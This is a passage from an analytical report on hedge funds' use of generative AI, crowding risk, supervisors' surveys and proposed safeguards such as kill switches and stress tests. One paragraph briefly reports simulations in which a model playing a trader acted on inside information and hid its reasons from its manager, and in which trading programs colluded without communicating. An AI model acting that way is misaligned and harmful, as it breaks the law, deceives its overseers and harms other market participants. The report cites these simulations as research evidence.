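Hedge funds rarely disclose how they use AI, so Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, inferred it from their trades. They had ChatGPT assess companies' prospects from earnings calls, then checked how well those assessments explained each fund's quarterly changes in holdings:

reliance on AI = R² with financial data and AI assessments − R² with financial data alone

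If financial data explain 20% of the variation in a fund's trades and adding the AI assessments raises this to 26%, the fund's reliance on AI is 6 percentage points. By this method, 21% of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022, over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024.

*Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds that relied more on AI performed better after ChatGPT's release. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI reliance was associated with an extra 2–4% a year in risk-adjusted returns. An earlier version of the paper put the gain for adopters at 3–5% and used ChatGPT outages as further evidence. Other kinds of investment company had no significant gains. Large, older and more active hedge funds benefited, as did those that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT's release.

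Better funds may adopt new technology first, in which case they would have earned more anyway. Sheng and colleagues address this by comparing the two groups before and after the release:

estimated effect = (lead of high-reliance funds after) − (lead of high-reliance funds before)

If high-reliance funds led by 1 point before ChatGPT and 4 points after, the estimated effect is 3 points. Subtracting the earlier lead removes any lasting difference in skill, but not advantages that appeared at the same time as ChatGPT. For example, funds with AI specialists might have recognised earlier which companies would profit from the AI boom, and the usual risk adjustments may not fully remove the effect of their exposure to those companies.

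The measure of reliance may also be unreliable. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, yet the method identifies a fifth of hedge funds as users that year. Programmers could use the underlying model from March, so some early adoption is plausible, and the estimated false positive rate is only about 2%. But a fund whose analysts are good at interpreting earnings calls might make the same trades as one that asks ChatGPT. The short sellers who traded in line with AI sentiment before ChatGPT existed raise the same doubt. In a survey of fund managers, the funds that reported using AI also tended to score higher on the measure, which provides some reassurance.

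Sheng and colleagues found a larger difference between individual trades. Trades in line with ChatGPT's assessments earned an average of 2.57% per quarter, compared with 0.35% for trades that went against them. This is good evidence that the assessments had value but weaker evidence that the funds used them, because trades that happen to match a predictive signal will do well whether or not the fund used it.

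### Do signals fade as more investors use them?

If more than half of hedge funds extract the same information from the same earnings calls, the advantage of doing so should shrink. Little direct evidence on this exists so far. Lopez-Lira and Tang's news-headline strategy became less profitable between 2021 and 2024, but Gao and colleagues found a stronger headline signal in 2024 than in earlier years. Neither study measured how many investors were trading on the signals.

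To show that AI causes the decline in alpha, researchers have to rule out other reasons why funds' returns converge. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* proposes testing whether alpha shrinks fastest when many funds use AI and their signals are similar. By contrast, the growth of index funds would make returns converge uniformly, and shared risk software would affect funds whether or not they used AI. The paper also proposes repeating the test on funds that do not use AI, where the combination of widespread AI use and similar signals should make no difference.

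The difficult part is measuring how similar the signals are. The paper suggests using the strongest common factor in AI funds' holdings and the similarity of the language in their official filings. But funds can have similar holdings for reasons other than AI, and they can use the same fashionable words while trading differently.

### Crowding without a shared model

Similar quantitative funds lost money together long before language models existed. In August 2007, several funds that chose shares by formula suffered heavy losses within days, although the overall market had moved little when the losses began. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) reconstructed the episode using a simple strategy of the same general type. The strategy lost almost 7% in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. A fund using it with positions worth six times its own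 money would have lost about 40% before the recovery.

They suggest that at least one large fund sold quickly, perhaps to raise cash, and pushed prices against every fund with a similar portfolio. Other funds then reduced their positions too. This remains a hypothesis because the funds kept their holdings secret, but the rapid recovery suggests that forced sales, not news about the companies, had moved the prices. The funds could have similar portfolios without sharing a program because their researchers had studied the same price data and much of the same academic work, and had arrived at similar formulas.

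Smaller versions of this still happen. Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025) reports that these funds lost an average of 3.6% in less than a month as they tried to leave crowded trades, particularly bets on falling prices. Mackenzie and Cooper's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* cites a similar account from Goldman Sachs of losses in early summer 2026.

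Later that summer, the hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded it after publishing a widely read essay on where AI was heading, and he invested according to that view. The fund made large bets on memory-chip makers and data-centre companies. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own on these bets.

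In July 2026, investors began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, and some memory-chip stocks fell by 30%. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to provide it, and the sales pushed prices down further, much like the selling loop described earlier. On 30 July, the investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares for more than 10% below market value. The fund lost 67% in July, according to a letter to investors seen by Reuters (Sen and Saini, 2026). In the letter, Aschenbrenner compared the events to a bank run.

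A fund that borrows three dollars for each dollar of its own loses everything if its holdings fall by 25%. Situational Awareness survived, so the reported borrowing probably applied to only part of its portfolio. The portfolio also included a large stake in Anthropic, then a private company. The fund's earlier gains were so large that it was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026).

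Accounts differ on whether rivals made the fall worse. Roytburg, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that other traders worked out what the fund owned and sold those stocks short, expecting it to have to sell. 赵 reports in *数据显示：“AI股神”不是被空头击溃的，是“自找”的*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that the data firm S3 Partners found no sign of a coordinated attack. For about half of the fund's ten largest holdings, the number of shares sold short had stayed the same or fallen. S3's founder blames concentrated, crowded positions and too much debt. A few rivals may still have bet against the fund, since each trader's intentions can't be inferred from total short sales.

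Many other funds also held these stocks. Hedgeweek's *AI rout sees tech hedge funds record worst monthly performance since 2008* reports that technology hedge funds lost 7.0% on average in July, their worst month since January 2008. When AI stocks reversed, the shares most widely held by hedge funds had their worst month relative to the S&P 500 in more than 20 years of Goldman Sachs data, according to Hedgeweek.

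None of these reports attributes the crowding to language models. Investors' shared view of AI's future, which some backed with borrowed money, was enough to cause it. Yet the holdings and prices would have looked much the same if the investors had all followed one chatbot, especially since the chatbots in Carlin and colleagues' study also favoured chipmakers. To distinguish between these causes, researchers would need records of which investors consulted which model before trading, and what answers they received.

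## What supervisors have found and proposed

Supervisors can ask firms whether they use AI, while researchers who study orders and prices have to infer it. Supervisors' surveys show that most large financial firms now use generative AI. The surveys provide much less evidence on how often it influences investment decisions, and none on how much money those decisions involve.

### Three different kinds of use

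Figures for the adoption of generative AI mean little unless it is clear which uses they count. They may include both a bank whose staff translate emails with a chatbot and a fund whose agent buys shares without human approval, but only the fund's use can move share prices.

A high share of large firms use generative AI in some way. In a speech in autumn 2026, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that nearly 90% of the euro area's significant banks use it, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Chronicle.lu's *ALFI Survey Finds 97% Use Generative AI, Only 19% Advanced* (2026) gives a figure of 97% for Luxembourg's fund industry. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports a lower share from a survey of capital markets firms, nearly half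 of which had generative AI in production, a measure that excludes experiments.

The most detailed figures on investment come from *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA. It covers 728 firms, which described their use of all kinds of AI in the third quarter of 2025. They listed 836 uses, about half of them still in development. Most were for drafting, data processing, coding and similar support work. Only 54 were for core investment tasks: 20 in portfolio risk management, 19 in portfolio optimisation, 10 in algorithmic trading, 3 in high-frequency trading and 2 in automated advice. At most about 7% of the firms reported such uses. The share using generative AI for these tasks could be smaller still, because only 44% of all the uses relied on it.

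But a fund manager who asks a chatbot to summarise a company's accounts and then buys the shares may report this use as summarising. AMF (2026), a study by France's market regulator, lists helping managers make decisions among the main uses at fund companies. Sheng and colleagues inferred from trades that nearly 60% of hedge funds relied on AI in 2024. The gap between 7% and 60% comes partly from the method and partly from the kind of firm studied. No survey cited here gives the share of firms that use generative AI in investment decisions.

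There is no separate figure for trading without approval. Lagarde cited a 2026 survey in which 5% of asset managers said they gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. If their answers are accurate, at most 5% of those managers let AI trade without approval, since the figure includes those who only let it make recommendations. ESMA also reports 5%, but that is the share of uses of any kind in which no human is involved. It amounts to about 42 uses, many of which may have nothing to do with trading.

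ESMA's sample also limits what its figures can show. Participation was voluntary, and ESMA said the results did not necessarily represent all EU securities firms, according to Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal*. Portugal and Malta supplied about 44% of the responses, while Germany supplied ten and Luxembourg, Europe's largest fund centre, five. At least 63% of the firms had fewer than 50 employees. Size matters because 96% of large firms used AI or planned to, while 65% of the smallest had no use for it.

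The survey's best-known result, that seven in ten firms expect to invest more in AI, also needs correcting. One ESMA slide gives 70%, but another shows that 50% planned to invest more, 20% planned to invest the same and 30% did not know. Excluding the undecided firms gives 71%, which may explain the higher figure.

None of these surveys measures the share of trading done by AI. If five asset managers out of a hundred let AI trade, they might manage 1% of the money or half of it. The effect of a shared error on prices depends on that amount, so a small number of firms is only mildly reassuring.

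### How few providers there are

The evidence that firms depend on a few providers is stronger. In ESMA's survey, 47% of firms relied mainly on Microsoft for AI services, 20% on OpenAI and 8% on Amazon. Only 8% of the providers firms named were based in the EU. Commercial models powered 81% of generative AI uses.

Dividing 1 by the sum of the squares of these shares gives an effective number of providers of about 3.6, so the market is as concentrated as one with three or four equal providers. The chatbot market in Kohli's simulation is more concentrated, with an effective number of 1.5.

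However, firms that name different providers may be using the same model, because Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. If every firm that named Microsoft or OpenAI were using the same one, the effective number would fall to about 2.2. Amazon's cloud offers models from several developers, so two of its customers may be using different ones. Almost half of the generative uses let the model look up information in the firm's own or other documents, and 15% involved further training. Either could lead two firms to get different answers from the same underlying model.

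The ECB addressed dependence in November 2026 in Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), which draws on surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and recent research. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper's main finding is that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. For example, a bank that scores loans and a fund that picks shares might depend on the same model, and both could lend to or invest in companies whose business AI is changing. Weistroffer calls for better data on AI use and warns that existing surveys use different definitions and cannot be compared directly.

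The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which contains the paper, treats heavy reliance on a few providers as an operational risk, alongside cyberattacks. This concern is narrower than the risk of a common error in valuing shares.

### An outage is not a shared error

Official documents often discuss both provider failures and model errors under "concentration", although the two need different remedies. Customers know at once when a provider fails because they lose a tool, but when a model is wrong about a company, they keep trading and may not find out for weeks.

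Europe had a case of the first kind in June 2026. Lagarde said in the same speech that European users abruptly lost access to two advanced models when an American export-control order led the provider to suspend it. Access to one returned weeks later, while the other remained limited to organisations that the American government had vetted. The studies of ChatGPT outages suggest that shorter interruptions reduce stock trading volume and may make prices absorb news more slowly.

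A second supplier is good protection against outages and poor protection against errors. Suppose each of two models is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the other. Both are then down 0.01% of the time. Now suppose each misjudges 1% of companies. If p is that error rate and r is the correlation between the two models' errors, the chance that both misjudge the same company is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

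With r = 0.40, which Begin and colleagues measured between different models on quiz questions, the chance of a joint error is 0.41%. Adding a second supplier therefore makes a joint error only about two and a half times rarer than a single error, whereas a joint outage is a hundred times rarer than a single outage. The outage figure is too optimistic if both models run in the same data centre.

In ESMA's survey, 69% of firms named a second provider and 41% named a third. A second provider should help many of these firms through an outage if it can do the same work as the first.

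### What the official warnings rest on

Official warnings about shared errors have been conditional from the start. Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *The rise of artificial intelligence*, wrote for the ECB that widespread adoption "may harbour the potential" for more herding and market correlation. They added that risks from concentration might grow if many firms used AI and few companies supplied it. Two years later, the surveys show that both conditions hold for generative AI in general, but don't establish this for its use in trading.

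In the same year, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, named dependence on outside providers, market correlations and cyberattacks among the main risks. Its report recommends closer monitoring, according to Altiorem's summary, *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. Gambacorta, in slides on work at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, lists "model herding" as a systemic risk. These are arguments about what could happen and include no measurements of how similarly investors' models behave.

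The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed funds typically took more than a year. Fast trading would let the AI funds sell quickly in a crisis, but it isn't evidence that they make the same mistakes.

Cecchetti and co-authors (ESRB, 2025) give the most complete theoretical analysis, in a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system. They examine which features of AI could affect the known sources of systemic risk and propose policies based on their findings. They warn, among other things, that firms with similar models could react to a shock in the same way and reinforce price moves.

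Lagarde repeated this warning in her speech of 30 September, published by the ECB as *Where AI risks meet* (2026) and dated 1 October on its website. Her evidence came from surveys of AI use and from simulations. In one simulation, a model playing a trader acted on inside information and hid its reasons from its manager. In another, trading programs learned to collude without communicating, as in the work of Dou and colleagues. These simulations show that AI can behave badly in an artificial market, but they don't test whether investors using the same model make the same errors.

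The Bank of England has gone furthest towards proposing emergency powers. On 30 June 2026, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded the same way to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). She also said that investors still used AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that the use of agents could grow quickly, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The Bank is exploring kill switches for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). It has also worked with the BIS and Germany's Bundesbank on simulations of herding. In September its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to Popowicz's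 *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026).

Breeden's argument depends on its "if", and the experiments described earlier give that condition mixed support. False commentary misled every model that Ross and colleagues tested, while the models in the Federal Reserve's experiment ignored the crowd. The same uncertainty applies to bank runs. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that agents might move deposits faster than banks can respond. It is safe to assume that agents would act quickly, but identical copies of one model did not all withdraw at once in the fund experiment by Anand and colleagues.

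Central bankers at the conference in Portugal where Breeden spoke generally agreed that AI could create problems they cannot yet imagine, according to Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).

Supervisors also missed the more easily imagined risk that AI would fail to deliver the expected returns. Kerbl (2025) compared five official reports on AI and financial stability and found that none considered how this would affect finance. A year later, doubts about those returns set off the fall in AI shares that nearly destroyed Situational Awareness. The ECB did discuss the danger in its November 2026 review.

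### What each safeguard would do

The proposals below address different failures, and some are already law for ordinary trading programs.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before use | One firm's faulty model | Repeated tests whenever the supplier updates the model | EU law requires tests of algorithms that place orders |
| Reporting which models firms use | Supervisors not knowing how concentrated use is | Record-keeping and confidentiality | EU firms must register their technology contracts, but not the model behind each trade |
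| Stress tests with AI agents | Shared errors and shared selling rules | Secure copies of many firms' agents, and many repeated runs | Proposal |
| Limits on trading in stress | Sales that force further sales | Delays for investors who need cash | EU firms must limit their own algorithms' orders; a market-wide cap on AI trading is a proposal |
| Kill switches | Agents out of control | Loss of buyers as well as sellers | EU law requires one at each firm that trades by algorithm; the Bank of England is exploring wider ones |
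| Trading halts | Falls too fast for people to check the cause | Nobody can trade | In force in the EU and the United States |

Testing can catch an error such as Claude 3.5's confusion over reversed colours, but each firm tests alone and so can't tell whether other firms have the same weakness. If many firms rely on the same public benchmark, testing might even lead them to choose the same model. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading also don't cover a manager who reads a chatbot's advice and places the order personally, which is closer to how most firms seem to use the technology. ESMA considers existing rules adequate for now, with clarifications where needed. Breeden says regulators must keep asking whether rules that apply regardless of the technology are enough.

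Supervisors could use a register of models to see where a single outage could do harm. It would be less useful for predicting trades, because Li and Bandyopadhyay found that the models firms have installed can differ from those that respond to a given piece of news. A log of which model and version contributed to each order would be more informative, and would give researchers some of the records they lack.

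A stress test could find errors that no firm would notice alone. A supervisor might show the same false report to the agents of 20 funds and calculate how far their combined orders would move the price. It could then give the agents the new price and see whether they sell again. The test would have to use unfamiliar scenarios, since an agent trained on data about the 2020 crash may trade based on how that crash ended. It would also need many runs, because the same agent can trade differently each time.

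Trading limits address forced sales but not the error that started them. In Kohli's simulation of AI wealth advice, trading limits reduced extreme falls less than giving clients different selling thresholds did. Limits also delay correct trades, so a price that should fall stays too high for longer.

A market-wide kill switch is the least selective of these tools because it removes AI buyers as well as AI sellers. Suppose AI agents want to sell $60 million of a falling share and buy $50 million, while other investors want to sell $40 million and buy $10 million. Switching off the agents cuts total selling from $100 million to $40 million and total buying from $60 million to $10 million. Net selling falls from $40 million to $30 million, but the remaining sellers have a much harder time finding buyers. Switching off only the agents that are clearly malfunctioning makes more sense, provided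 someone can identify them in time and manage the positions they leave behind.

Trading halts avoid this problem because they apply to everyone. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again at 13%. At 20% it stops until the next day. A pause gives people time to find out that a headline is false, but a fund that has broken its borrowing limit still has to sell when trading resumes. The falls that Kohli's simulated agents caused by themselves were also well below these thresholds, at about 2% over five days in extreme cases.

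Oversight of the providers is further along than most of these ideas. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets requirements for technology suppliers to financial firms, and Britain gives regulators direct oversight of providers whose failure could affect many institutions, according to Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*. Both sets of rules are mainly about keeping services running, so a model that stayed available but consistently overvalued chipmakers would not break them.

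### Should firms have to use different models?

Requiring firms to use different models would address shared errors more directly, but some firms would then have to use less accurate ones. Whether the market gains depends on how much accuracy they give up. Under the variance formula given earlier, the average estimate of many investors is typically wrong by s × √r, where s is each investor's typical error and r is the correlation between errors. If everyone uses the best model, with s = 10% and r = 0.7, the average is typically wrong by 8.4%. If a diversity rule lowers r to 0.4 but raises s to 12%, that error falls to 7.6% and the market price becomes more accurate. If the rule raises s to 14% instead, the error rises to 8.9%, and both the investors and the market are worse off. With r at 0.4, the price becomes more accurate only if s stays below 13.2%.

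Even in the favourable case, each investor gets a less accurate model so that the market can have a better price. An asset manager with a legal duty to its clients would find that hard to justify unless the rule bound its competitors too. The rule might also achieve less than the example assumes, because the most capable models tend to share more errors even when they come from different companies. Firms forced to switch could then lose as much accuracy as in the example while r hardly changed.
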